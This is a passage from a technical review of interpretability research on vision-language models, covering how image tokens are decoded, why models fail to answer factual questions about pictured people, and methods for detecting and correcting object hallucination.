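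These results also make it plausible that an inspection prompt could get a name from an input-layer image token, at least in LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP. But the model had all the image tokens at once, and a single token over an eyebrow may not contain enough information to name Williams.

*Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports more encouraging results for early image tokens. In PaliGemma2-10B, patching image states from early or middle layers into later ones raised the score of the correct answer. In Qwen2-VL-2B, patching them from layers 2 to 4 into layers 25 to 27 left the output almost unchanged, while doing the same to text tokens ruined it. The Qwen2-VL result is weak support, because if the model no longer uses its image tokens by those later layers, almost any vector could replace them without affecting the output. Patching the text tokens would be destructive in any case, since they include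 the final position, which produces the answer, and the patch sets it back some 20 layers. The improvement in PaliGemma2 is stronger evidence, because the patch could raise the score only if the model still used the image tokens after the patch.

### Answering questions about a pictured person

A model may recognise Robin Williams in a photograph and know who his spouse was, yet fail to answer "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?" Cohen and colleagues built the PopVQA dataset to study this problem. It contains 15,395 pictures of well-known subjects from Wikidata, mostly celebrities, with at least two factual questions about each. Each question has one version that names the subject and another that refers to the picture.

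The table covers only subjects that each model could name from the picture. Accuracy is averaged over subjects, and the last column gives the drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy with a written name.

| Model | Subjects named | Picture | Written name | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% | 39% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP | 844 | 21.6% | 37.8% | 43% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP | 660 | 20.1% | 37.7% | 47% |
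| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% | 9% |

Qwen2-VL's average loss is only 4.3 percentage points partly because the average includes paintings. The model did much better on paintings when given the image (44.5%) than when given the title (27.6%), probably because a painting's style offers clues to the answer. Excluding paintings from the average raises the loss to about 7 points.

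Cohen and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's limited depth. If the model uses 20 of its 32 layers to identify the person in the picture, only 12 remain for finding the spouse. Consistent with this, when asked for a subject's spouse, parent or child, the models often gave the subject's own name, as though they had stopped after identifying the subject.

But another of their results counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which late recognition causes the loss. In the LLaVA-MORE models, they compared subjects that survived a freeze from the first five layers with those that needed more processing. The early group should have lost less accuracy, but it lost more, at 18.2 points compared with 15.4 for the late group with CLIP, and 18.3 compared with 17.0 with SigLIP. As a share of the accuracy with a written name, the early group did lose slightly less (41% compared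 with 44% with CLIP, and 44% compared with 50% with SigLIP), but most of the loss remained. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity is present early in these cases but doesn't reach the query tokens in time to help.

### Too late for the layers that store facts

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific explanation, based on which layers run before the model identifies what is in the image. When a text model reads "Perito Moreno Glacier", feed-forward steps in its early layers add stored facts, such as the country, at the positions of the name. Attention at the answer position then extracts the requested fact, as summarised in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026). If a VLM recognises the glacier only in the middle layers, the early feed-forward steps have already run without the name.

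Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 VLMs on 1,000 questions each, again excluding pictures the model couldn't identify. For VLMs built on an existing language model, the "written name" figures come from that original model, called the backbone. The last two columns show accuracy when the model wrote out some reasoning first.

| Model | Written name | Picture | Written name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
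|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures, but four of those losses were four points or less, which is about what sampling error could produce. The clearest losses were in LLaVA and Pixtral models. Pixtral-Large lost 12 points, so a very large model can have the problem too.

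To find the parts involved, Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the name's tokens or the image tokens and estimated how much each attention or feed-forward step contributed to the resulting change in the prediction. For a step with output $H(t)$ at position $t$, the score is

$$a(t) = \Big|\sum_d G_d(t)\,\big(H_d^{\text{clean}}(t) - H_d^{\text{noisy}}(t)\big)\Big|$$

where $d$ runs over the entries of the vector and $G$ is the gradient of the change in the prediction. In the text models, two sites stood out: early layers at the name, and middle to late layers at the final position. The LLaVA models used only the second site when they answered from pictures. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both.

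Venhoff and colleagues then trained a linear classifier at each layer to recognise 50 kinds of object. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late ones, while in Gemma and Qwen it was high from the start. They conclude that LLaVA forms its representation of the subject late. But the classifiers used activations at the question's tokens, not the image tokens, so the result shows that the subject's identity reaches the question's tokens late. The image tokens may already have contained it, as the freezing experiment suggests for many subjects.

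For each LLaVA model, the causal test used 100 questions that the backbone answered correctly and the VLM did not. The researchers saved the backbone's early feed-forward outputs at the subject's name and inserted them into the VLM's run. Since the VLM's prompt contains no name, they used gradients to choose the position where the insertion would most favour the backbone's answer. This method, which they call heuristic patching, corrected 35% of the answers on average. Inserting the same outputs at a random position corrected 16%.

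So the missing early outputs matter. But the comparison favours heuristic patching, which used the backbone's answer to choose the position. The inserted vectors may also contain the fact already, such as "Argentina" for the glacier. The patch would then supply the answer, and its success wouldn't show that the VLM could have found the fact if it had recognised the glacier sooner.

Back-patching comes closer to testing that. It copies the image tokens' states from later layers into earlier ones in a second run of the same model:

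$$h_i^{d} \leftarrow h_i^{s}, \qquad d < s$$

The early layers then run again on a more developed representation. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) found that this patching improved VLMs' accuracy on visual tasks, most of all when it replaced states that matched text poorly with states that matched it better. For factual questions in the LLaVA models, however, it corrected only 13% of the answers, fewer than random patching. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the copied states came from layers 6 to 16, before the crossover, so they may still have lacked a usable identity. There is good evidence that LLaVA lacks the early factual outputs, but less evidence that earlier recognition would restore them.

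Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B largely avoid this problem. Gemma was trained on images and text together from the start, and Qwen2.5-VL had over 4 trillion tokens of multimodal training. Venhoff and colleagues think this extra training explains the difference, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that.

Writing out the reasoning also helped. It closed the gap for both Pixtral models and halved it for LLaVA-1.5-13B, but LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't improve. A name the model has written is ordinary text and passes through the early layers like any other name.

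### Newer models more often fail to recognise the subject

Many newer VLMs generate long reasoning before every answer, which should reduce the timing problem. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the errors of four such models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The models answered 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, a dataset of factual questions about pictured subjects. For each wrong answer, another language model was used to check whether the reasoning had identified the right subject.

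On average, 76.3% of the errors began with the wrong subject. When the researchers replaced the picture with the subject's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. Naming the subject would therefore fix roughly 65% of all errors ($0.763 \times 0.849$).

This doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because both discarded pictures that the model couldn't identify. For Pixtral-12B, those pictures made up about 24% of the examples. The depth explanation concerns what happens after recognition, so in these newer models it could account for at most the remaining 23.7% of errors, some of which must come from facts the models never learned. However, the split between recognition errors and later errors relies on the written reasoning, which may not match everything that happened inside the model.

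Min and colleagues also tested what helps recognition. They took questions that a model answered correctly in some attempts but not all, and inserted a sentence into a failed attempt before its first wrong guess. A distinctive visual clue, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 points compared with inserting nothing. A general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1 points. The clues were strong hints, because the researchers kept only those that let another model name the subject without seeing the picture. Even so, the results show that the models had the knowledge to name these subjects and that describing more of the scene rarely helped them use it.

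The same distinction applies to decoded image tokens. In one of their examples, a model given an image of a large white domed stadium on a brick campus guessed the University of Northern Iowa. The correct answer was Syracuse University, whose stadium is the Carrier Dome. If an inspection prompt returned "white dome" for those image tokens, the tokens would be describable, but the model would still have to connect the dome with Syracuse.

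## What image tokens show when a model names an object that is not there

In the experiments so far, the object or person was in the photograph. VLMs also mention objects that are not there, an error known as object hallucination. For example, a model describing a photograph of a slice of cake on a plate may add that a fork lies beside it. Decoding the image tokens can flag this mistake if none of them yields the word "fork". If some do, the mistake is already in the image tokens, and decoding would only repeat it. The studies below read the tokens with the logit lens or cosine similarity, not inspection prompts.

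### Scoring whether an object is present

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, apply the logit lens to every image token at every layer. An object's score is the highest probability that any of these readings gives to its name:

$$c_o = \max_{\ell,\, i}\; p_i^{\ell}(o)$$

They call $c_o$ the model's internal confidence in object $o$. If the vocabulary splits the name into pieces, they use the most probable piece.

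The same word scores very differently in two captions from InstructBLIP, another VLM. In one, a man holds a fork over a chocolate cake, and "fork" scores 97.46%. The other lists a fork among the utensils around a kitchen sink, and "fork" scores 0.07%.

To test the score more generally, Jiang and colleagues had InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 5,000 COCO pictures, then compared the real and hallucinated objects in the captions. They later tested two more models on 500 pictures. The table shows how often a real object scores higher than a hallucinated one (the area under the ROC curve). Guessing would give 0.50. The baseline is the probability the model gave the word when it wrote the caption.

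| Model | Output probability | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cambrian-1-8B | 0.73 | 0.83 |

In all four models, the image tokens are a better guide to whether an object is present than the model's own output. But in LLaVA-1.5, a hallucinated object still scores higher than a real one in about a third of comparisons. One likely reason is that the score is the maximum of 576 × 32 = 18,432 readings, so a single stray "fork" anywhere in the picture is enough for a high score. Real objects can also score too low. Jiang and colleagues suspect this happens with "person", because the tokens over a person may decode to "skier" or "girl" instead.

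### Removing an object's direction from the image tokens

If a caption's fork depends on something in the image tokens, changing them should remove it. Jiang and colleagues tested this with an editing method called ProjectAway:

1. Run the word "fork" through the language model as text and save its hidden state $t$ at a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the picture. At a chosen layer, compute the dot product of every image token $h$ with $t$.
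3. Where the dot product is positive, subtract a multiple of $t$ from the image token.
4. Let the model write its caption.

The subtraction in the third step is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{h \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\, t$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the edited token has no component left along $t$. Jiang and colleagues found that larger values worked better and used 3.5 for LLaVA-1.5. For example, if $h = (2, 1)$ and $t = (1, 0)$, an $\alpha$ of 1 gives $(0, 1)$, while 3.5 gives $(-5, 1)$. An $\alpha$ of 3.5 therefore reverses the "fork" component and makes it 2.5 times as large.

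When Jiang and colleagues targeted hallucinated objects one at a time, their edit removed 86.0% of them from LLaVA's captions and 83.3% from InstructBLIP's. The same edit removed only 6.9% and 16.2% of the real objects, respectively. They conclude that the image tokens represent hallucinated objects more weakly than real ones. The size of the gap may partly result from their choice of settings, since they rejected any that reduced the number of correct objects in the captions.

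It is less clear whether the image tokens caused the hallucinations. A reversed component may act as evidence against a fork and could override the language model's expectation of one, even if the original tokens contained nothing fork-like. An edit with $\alpha = 1$ would test this more cleanly. But the effect seems to depend on which word's direction is edited. When Jiang and colleagues removed the real objects' directions instead, the number of hallucinated objects in LLaVA's captions rose slightly, from 4,372 to 4,583, so disturbing the image tokens does not by itself reduce hallucination.

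When the edit targeted all the hallucinated objects at once, it removed 72.8% of them in LLaVA, but the total number of hallucinated objects fell only from 4,372 to 3,348. If both figures count objects in the same way, the edited captions must have contained more than 2,000 new hallucinated objects. The number of correct objects hardly changed.

These results depend on human labels to identify the hallucinations. In a more practical test on 500 pictures, the method targeted every object for which LLaVA's internal confidence was below 0.1. The number of hallucinated objects fell 24%, from 583 to 444.

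### Equal attention, different readings

Internal confidence is measured across the whole picture, so it can't show which part led the model to write "fork". In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead examined the image tokens that the model attends to as it writes an object's name. Their main tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B and 500 COCO pictures.

Wang and colleagues found that the model attends to the image about as much when it names a hallucinated object as when it names a real one. They found this in layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image is highest for words that name objects. The result contradicts the common explanation that models hallucinate because they pay too little attention to the image. The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports the same result for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, though the layers differ.

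Attention to the image in such late layers may not matter much to the answer. When Cohen and colleagues blocked it in the last third of LLaVA's layers, the model still named most celebrities and landmarks. The attended tokens are therefore a plausible place to look for the source of a word, but attention to them doesn't prove that the word came from there.

Logit lens readings at the most attended image tokens differ between real and hallucinated objects. When LLaVA correctly mentioned a suitcase, the logit lens returned fragments such as "suit" and "lug" (probably from "luggage") at these tokens. When it hallucinated a cell phone, the most attended tokens covered a blurry patch of ground, and the logit lens did not return "phone" there.

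### Two kinds of hallucination

Wang and colleagues then masked the attended regions in the picture and had the model write a new caption. The results led them to distinguish two kinds of hallucination:

- In *visual uncertainty*, the hallucinated object disappears from the new caption. The region is usually blurry or ambiguous, such as a round, ceramic-looking shape that the model called a bowl. The lens often returns another wrong word there. For a hallucinated handbag it returned "bottle", and for a bicycle "truck" or "motor".
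- In *contextual prior*, the object stays in the caption and attention moves to another region. The model seems to mention the object because it usually appears in such scenes, like a microwave in a kitchen. The lens often returns the right word for what is there. For the microwave it returned "vent", and for a hallucinated chair "lamp".

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual uncertainty was about twice as common as contextual prior, but the masking test can overstate visual uncertainty. A new caption may leave out the handbag simply because covering part of the picture changed the wording, particularly if the handbag came near the end of the original caption. Masking a random region of the same size would show how often this happens.

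*Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) provides separate evidence that some hallucinations have a visual source. It reports that setting about 1.5% of the image tokens to zero can remove much of the hallucination. In LLaVA-1.5, that would be about nine of the 576 tokens.

### The detection rule

Wang and colleagues turned the mismatch between words and readings into a test:

1. Select nouns that draw enough attention to the image in layers 20 to 27.
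2. For each noun, find the three most attended image tokens and take the top logit-lens word at each.
3. Treat the object as real if a decoded word is close enough in meaning to the noun, so that "vehicle" would support "car". Otherwise, treat it as hallucinated.
4. For each hallucinated object, mask the attended regions and generate a new caption to decide which kind it is.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 78.7% of the objects the rule flagged were hallucinated (its precision), and it flagged 79.6% of all hallucinated objects (its recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was about 0.79. A detector based on the amount of attention scored 0.68, as did Jiang and colleagues' internal confidence.

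The results depend heavily on the number of tokens. With only the most attended token, recall rose to 85.1% but precision fell to 58.8%, because the rule flagged many real objects. With five tokens, precision was 81.2% and recall was 66.9%. The published score is the best of five settings, apparently all tested on the same pictures, so performance on new pictures may be a little lower.

The rule missed about a fifth of the hallucinated objects. Some may have drawn too little attention to pass the first step. For the rest, decoding at least one attended token must have produced the object's name or something close to it. An absent object's name can therefore be read from the image tokens in a minority of cases.

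### Correcting the captions

The first correction, for visual uncertainty, masks the attended region with black or the picture's average colour and keeps the caption that the model then writes. Masking is certain to work on these objects because visual uncertainty is defined by the object's disappearance under masking. The benchmarks are more informative because they also count any new hallucinations and lost objects.

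The second correction, for contextual prior, changes the scores from which the model chooses its next word. It mixes the logit-lens scores of the most attended image token with the model's scores for the masked picture:

$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1-\alpha)\, W_U h_{\text{att}} + \alpha\, z_{\text{mask}}\big)$$

Here $h_{\text{att}}$ is the image token's hidden state and $z_{\text{mask}}$ contains the model's scores. Surprisingly, the best setting was $\alpha = 0$, which leaves out the model's scores and uses only the lens output for the image token. In the kitchen example, "a microwave" became "a ventilation system", which fits the lens output "vent".

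CHAIR, a benchmark for object hallucination, measures the percentage of captions with at least one hallucinated object. The table compares ordinary captions with those from the full method and from the strongest rival method for each model.

| Model | Ordinary captions | Strongest rival | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.8% | 29.8% | 26.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.8% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
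| Shikra-7B | 58.4% | 32.8% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.4% | 24.7% | 24.0% |

The improvement over ordinary captions is large, but the lead over the best competing method is at most 3 points, which could be sampling error with 500 captions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, masking alone reduced the rate to 34.2%, and the second correction alone to 40.8%.

The gain doesn't seem to come from mentioning fewer objects. On AMBER, a second benchmark, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucination fell from 32.0% to 14.7%, while the captions still mentioned about 51% of the objects in the images.

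The corrected captions can still contain odd words. In one, a parking lot's two benches became "two Hinweis signs". *Hinweis*, German for "notice", may have come directly from a logit-lens reading. The supplement also reports that in Qwen2-VL the lens returned meaningful words only in the last one or two layers. The detection rule performed worst on that model, with an F1 score of 0.70.

### The right word for the wrong part of the picture

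Finding a word somewhere in the image tokens doesn't show that it applies to what the question asks about. In an example from *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh et al., 2025), a model wrongly says that a person's hair is green. The person is wearing a green jacket, so the logit lens finds "green" in the image tokens and the check accepts the wrong answer.

Phukan and colleagues propose ContextualLens, which compares image tokens with the hidden states of the answer's own words. They average those states at one layer, compute the cosine similarity with every image token at another layer, and take the highest value as the score. Because the hidden states include information from the question, the state at "green" in an answer about hair can encode green *hair*, so a green jacket should match it less well.

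They tested the method on short questions about pictures. The table gives the results for Qwen2-VL-7B as average precision, which is higher when correct answers score above wrong ones. "Random" is the result for scores that contain no information.

| Question type | Random | Logit lens | Output probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute, such as colour | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
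| Comparison of two objects | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Spatial relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Number of objects | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |

The logit lens is close to random on the first three types. ContextualLens does better than the logit lens on all four types, but the model's output probability is more reliable on counts. In a second model, InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B, ContextualLens was only slightly better than output probability on attributes and no better on spatial relations.

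The study left out questions about whether an object exists, so it doesn't show that ContextualLens would detect an invented fork. The comparison is also less independent than it looks, because the model has attended to the image by the time it writes "fork". Its state at that word may resemble the plate's tokens because it took in information from them.

### Scattered attention and weak similarity

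Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, also compare object words with image tokens, but add a measure of how widely attention spreads over the picture. At each layer, they keep the 10% of patches with the most attention, group adjacent ones and discard very small groups. If the remaining groups hold a share $m$ of the attention, and $\hat{H}$ measures how evenly the attention outside the top 10% is spread (from 0 to 1), the dispersion score is

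$$\text{ADS} = (1 - m)\,\hat{H}$$

If a compact region over a camera held 60% of the attention and $\hat{H}$ were 0.8, the dispersion score would be 0.32. If compact regions held only 10% and $\hat{H}$ were 0.95, it would be about 0.86. Hallucinated objects had higher dispersion scores than real ones, and the words naming them were less similar to even the best-matching image tokens. Both differences were clearest in the early and middle layers.

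This is compatible with the equal attention that Wang and colleagues found, because two words can have the same total attention even if it is spread differently. But the studies disagree about the pattern. Wang and colleagues' maps show attention from hallucinated words concentrated on specific regions in layers 20 to 27, while Nguyen and colleagues describe scattered attention. The difference in layers may explain part of the disagreement.

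Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the two measures from all layers. Its best F1 score was 0.90, on InternVL-2.5-8B, which they report as 90% accuracy. On LLaVA-1.5-7B it scored 0.82, compared with 0.79 for Jiang and colleagues' method. That method had scored only 0.68 in Wang and colleagues' test, so results from different papers can't be ranked against each other.

The classifier did much worse on POPE's yes/no questions. Only 6.1% of the answers were hallucinations, and the F1 score fell to 0.41.

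Nguyen and colleagues attribute hallucinations mainly to the language model's expectations, whereas Wang and colleagues classify about two thirds as visual uncertainty. Weak similarity between the image tokens and the object's name can't show which cause is responsible, because an ambiguous streak on a tablecloth might also match "fork" poorly.

### Image tokens that always give the same word

*Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the most attended image tokens contain nothing about the picture, which contradicts the assumption behind reading them. The study recorded the top logit-lens word for each image token at every layer. In one LLaVA-1.5-7B example, a token over a phone decoded to meaningless words at first and to "phone" after layer 20. Two background tokens drew a lot of attention but decoded to "kwiet", a meaningless fragment, at most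 layers.

Chen and colleagues call these inert tokens. They first identify words such as "kwiet" that dominate the readings of highly attended tokens across many pictures. They then classify a token as inert if these words make up a large enough share of its readings. Inert tokens probably overlap with the sink tokens that Fan and colleagues found to be nearly the same in every picture.

Such tokens could cause errors in Wang and colleagues' rule. If the three most attended tokens over a real suitcase were all inert, the rule would find no matching word and flag the suitcase as a hallucination. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that attention to uninformative tokens may add noise.

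In the 300 attention heads that attend most to the image, inert tokens also received a larger share of the image attention when the model wrote hallucinated words than when it wrote real ones. This is a correlation, and the model may attend to inert tokens by default when the image contains nothing relevant.

Chen and colleagues then increased attention to the image in the heads that usually attend to informative tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 48.2% to 18.2%, and overall accuracy in naming objects stayed about the same. But the change strengthened those heads' attention to all image tokens, including inert ones, so the result doesn't show that inert tokens cause hallucinations.

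### A fork beside a plate

Suppose a photograph shows a slice of cake on a white plate, with a folded napkin and a bright streak on the tablecloth. There is no fork, but the model's caption describes one beside the plate. The table applies each account to this case. The readings are illustrative, not measured.

| Account | At the plate | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | "Plate" scores high and "fork" low | "Fork" scores low at every token |
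| Wang and colleagues: visual uncertainty | Reads "plate" but draws little attention | The streak draws the attention and reads "knife"; masking it removes the fork from the caption |
| Wang and colleagues: contextual prior | Draws the attention and reads "plate"; masking it doesn't remove the fork | Attention moves to the napkin, which reads "nap" |
| Phukan and colleagues | Low similarity to the caption's "fork" | Low similarity everywhere |
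| Nguyen and colleagues | Weak similarity and a little attention | Weak similarity, with attention scattered over the table |
| Chen and colleagues | Reads "plate" | A patch of tablecloth draws much of the attention and reads "kwiet" |

Several of these could be true of the same picture. In both kinds described by Wang and colleagues, the lens does not return "fork" at the attended tokens, so the two differ most clearly in what happens after masking.

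A plate token could decode strongly to "fork", though none of the accounts predicts this. The vision encoder may have learned to associate plates with forks from captions of set tables, so that a plate token contains something fork-like. Both internal confidence and Wang and colleagues' rule would then classify the hallucinated fork as real.

### What an inspection prompt could add, and what it could invent

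Patching the same tokens into an inspection prompt might help clarify the ambiguous streak. A logit-lens reading of "knife" looks like a second wrong object, but a description prompt might return "thin shiny line", which would show that the token encodes a shape the model could have mistaken for a fork. For the token at the plate, an answer like "white dish" would suggest that the token correctly encodes the plate even though the caption is wrong.

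A prompt may also work where the logit lens fails for other reasons. In Qwen2-VL, Wang and colleagues could read little with the logit lens before the last layers, but LatentLens found fitting words for more than half of the image tokens, averaged over the layers. A prompt about colour could also target the token over the person's hair, making green from the jacket less likely to count as support.

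The main danger is that the prompt leads the language model to add the fork. If the patched vector encodes only a plate, the model may continue with "a plate with a fork and knife", because those words often occur together. The same association may have put the fork in the caption, so the decoded text would make it look as if the vector encoded a fork. Asking "What lies next to x?" would make the model more likely to add one, as would demonstrations that mention cutlery. A prompt that asks only for the name of the object at the placeholder makes such guesses less likely.

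The usual controls for answers that come from the prompt apply here. The most useful one is a plate token from a picture in which the model correctly mentions no fork, because it triggers the same associations. The researcher would patch plate tokens from three groups of similar photographs, using the same prompt and layers:

- photographs with a real fork beside the plate;
- photographs without a fork in which the model invents one;
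- photographs without a fork in which the model doesn't mention one.

If the second and third groups yield "fork" equally often, the word probably comes from the prompt or from something common to all plates. If the second group yields it more often, the image tokens differ in a way that favours a fork. Because of causal masking, the caption can't have caused that difference.

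## When the image tokens hold the right answer and the model still gets it wrong

Besides hallucinating objects that aren't in a picture, such as a fork, models make mistakes about objects that are there. For example, a model may answer "green" when asked for the colour of a red traffic light. The image tokens over the light may never have encoded the right colour, or they may have encoded it and the model failed to use it. The answer is "green" in both cases, so we have to look inside the model to tell which happened.

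Two studies from October 2026 conclude that VLMs often hold the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. Both use the logit lens rather than inspection prompts, and only one applies it to the image tokens.

### Estimating how often the evidence was there

*Encoded but Unused* tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,074 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset that labels objects with their attributes. Each prompt gave the image first, then asked for the colour, material or shape of one object and listed the possible answers.

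For each question, the researchers applied the logit lens to the image tokens inside the object's labelled box. They ignored the top word and asked how the correct answer ranked against its competitors:

$$s = \frac{\text{number of competing items ranked below the correct word}}{\text{number of competing items}}$$

For a colour question, the competing answers are the other ten colours, each in four spellings. For the object's name, they are the rest of the vocabulary. The researchers combined the scores within the box at each layer, then trained a small classifier on the scores from all layers. An error counts as unused evidence if the classifiers detect both the object and its correct attribute.

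On labelled test cases, this readout separated correct attributes from incorrect ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 for LLaVA and 0.90 for Qwen. Jiang and colleagues' internal confidence, restricted to the same box, reached 0.80 and 0.78. The researchers then applied their method to the models' errors and estimated that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's and 70.0% of Qwen's.

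The classifiers make mistakes, so the study also derives a lower bound. The researchers added noise to the object, enough to weaken it but not enough to make the answer unrecognisable, and ran the classifiers again. If $\mu$ is the true share of errors in which the evidence was encoded, then

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{no detection})}{P(\text{no detection after adding noise})}$$

The classifiers find no evidence in about 16 of every 100 LLaVA errors, and the published bound implies that they find none in about 69% of the noisy versions. The bound assumes that they also find none in at least 69% of the errors that truly lack the evidence. If $n$ of the 100 errors lack it, at least $0.69n$ of them must be among the 16, so $n$ is at most 23 and at least 77 errors had the evidence. The study's exact lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

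### What could make the share too high

The assumption behind the bound could fail when a token favours the wrong answer. Suppose the tokens over the traffic light rank "green" first and "red" second among the colours. "Red" still outranks 36 of its 40 competitors and scores 0.9, which might be enough for the classifier to detect it. Noise would disrupt this ranking, so the classifier's error rate could be lower on noisy pictures than on clear ones. Running the same classifier on the model's wrong answers would help test for this. If it detected "green" as often as "red", the tokens would be ambiguous rather than correct.

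Some errors may also be disagreements about labels. The researchers merged many shades into 11 colours and put "off white" under gray, so a model that calls an off-white wall white is marked wrong.

The classifiers also have an advantage over the model because they use the labelled box to locate the object. The photographs contain over 17 objects on average, so the model can fail by reading the colour of the wrong object. That is a different mistake from finding the right object and not using its colour, but the study counts both as unused evidence.

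One result counts against simple guessing. When the researchers almost completely replaced the object with noise, detection among LLaVA's errors fell to 10.4%, so the surroundings and a fixed preference for common words seldom trigger the classifiers.

The researchers then tried to correct the errors by increasing attention from the text to the object's tokens at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifiers had detected evidence and 12% of the others, but it also made 4.74% of the correct answers wrong. The higher rate suggests that the classifiers detect something the model can use. But about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, and it is unclear whether the model could have used the evidence in those cases.

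### The plate, the hat and the bowl

An earlier or later layer might have given a different estimate, because objects become readable at different depths. In the study's LLaVA example, "hat" and "bowl" are readable in the earliest layers, but "plate" is readable only from the middle layers. Attributes also vary in depth. "White" and "round" appear along with "plate", while "red" and "glass" appear later than "hat" and "bowl".

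The order also varies between attributes and models. In Qwen, evidence of an object's material was already strong in the early layers, while evidence of its colour and name rose sharply near the end. A researcher who read only one middle layer could conclude that the plate's tokens contain its colour and that many of Qwen's tokens do not contain colour. This is another reason to try an inspection prompt on several source layers before calling an attribute absent.

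### Reading the answer at the last text position

In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Genpei Zhang (2026) examined 200 errors from each of three models on POPE's yes/no questions about objects. Zhang applied the logit lens at the last text position, from which the model produces its reply, so the readings show the answer as it develops and not the content of any image token. The lens ranked the correct answer first in at least one middle layer in 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors, 91.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 68.5% of InternVL3-8B's.

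The study sorts errors into three classes according to this reading and the model's usual bias towards "yes" or "no":

- In *prior override*, the wrong answer follows the model's usual bias, whatever the middle layers show.
- In *encoded but disconnected*, the wrong answer goes against the bias, and the correct answer came first in a middle layer.
- In *perception failure*, the wrong answer goes against the bias, and the correct answer never came first in those layers.

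| Class | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior override | 26% | 79% | 42% |
| Encoded but disconnected | 74% | 9% | 8% |
| Perception failure | 0% | 12% | 50% |

These names imply more than the definitions support. When a model wrongly answered "no", the middle layers showed "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases. When it wrongly answered "yes", they showed "no" in fewer than 5%. A constant bias towards "yes" in the middle layers would produce this pattern without any information from the picture. In LLaVA, 74% of the errors were wrong "no" answers, almost exactly the share of errors in which the lens found the correct answer. One test of this explanation would be to check whether the middle layers also show "yes" when the model correctly answers "no".

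The InternVL3 figures also conflict. If half of the model's errors had no correct reading in the middle layers, the lens can't have found one in 68.5% of the same errors.

### Why the patching null says little

To test whether the middle-layer reading affects the answer, Genpei Zhang took the run that gave the wrong answer and patched single positions with states from a second picture, for which the model had answered correctly. Patching at the level of whole layers almost never corrected the answer. The best combination of layer and position corrected 0 of 50 pairs in LLaVA, 0 of 44 in Qwen and 1 of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer is not causally active.

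But the choice of the second picture makes this result hard to interpret. Suppose a photograph contains a chair and the model wrongly answers "no". The study required a second picture with the opposite correct answer, so that picture has no chair, and the model correctly answers "no" to it. Inserting the state from the second picture therefore favors "no" again, yet only a change to "yes" counts as a success. Even if the inserted state completely determined the answer, we would expect no successes.

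A question with more than two possible answers would avoid this. If the light is red and the model outputs "green", the second picture could show a blue light. If the model answered "blue" after the patch, that would show that the state carries the colour the model outputs.

Patching individual attention heads gave one exception, a head in layer 20 of InternVL3. Replacing its output changed 13 of 50 answers to the correct one. In a separate sample, the same patch changed 32% of answers and a random vector of equal length changed 14%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Since the second picture favoured the wrong answer, these changes look more like disruption than a transfer of evidence. For Qwen, the study reports 12,600 patched runs without a success, but the factors it lists multiply to 100,800, so the actual number of runs is unclear.

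A different intervention added the scores from LLaVA's layer 12 back to the final scores and corrected 85.9% of the errors in the "encoded but disconnected" class. Every error in that class is a wrong "no", so this would also happen if layer 12 were just biased towards "yes". The study doesn't claim that the method improves overall accuracy.

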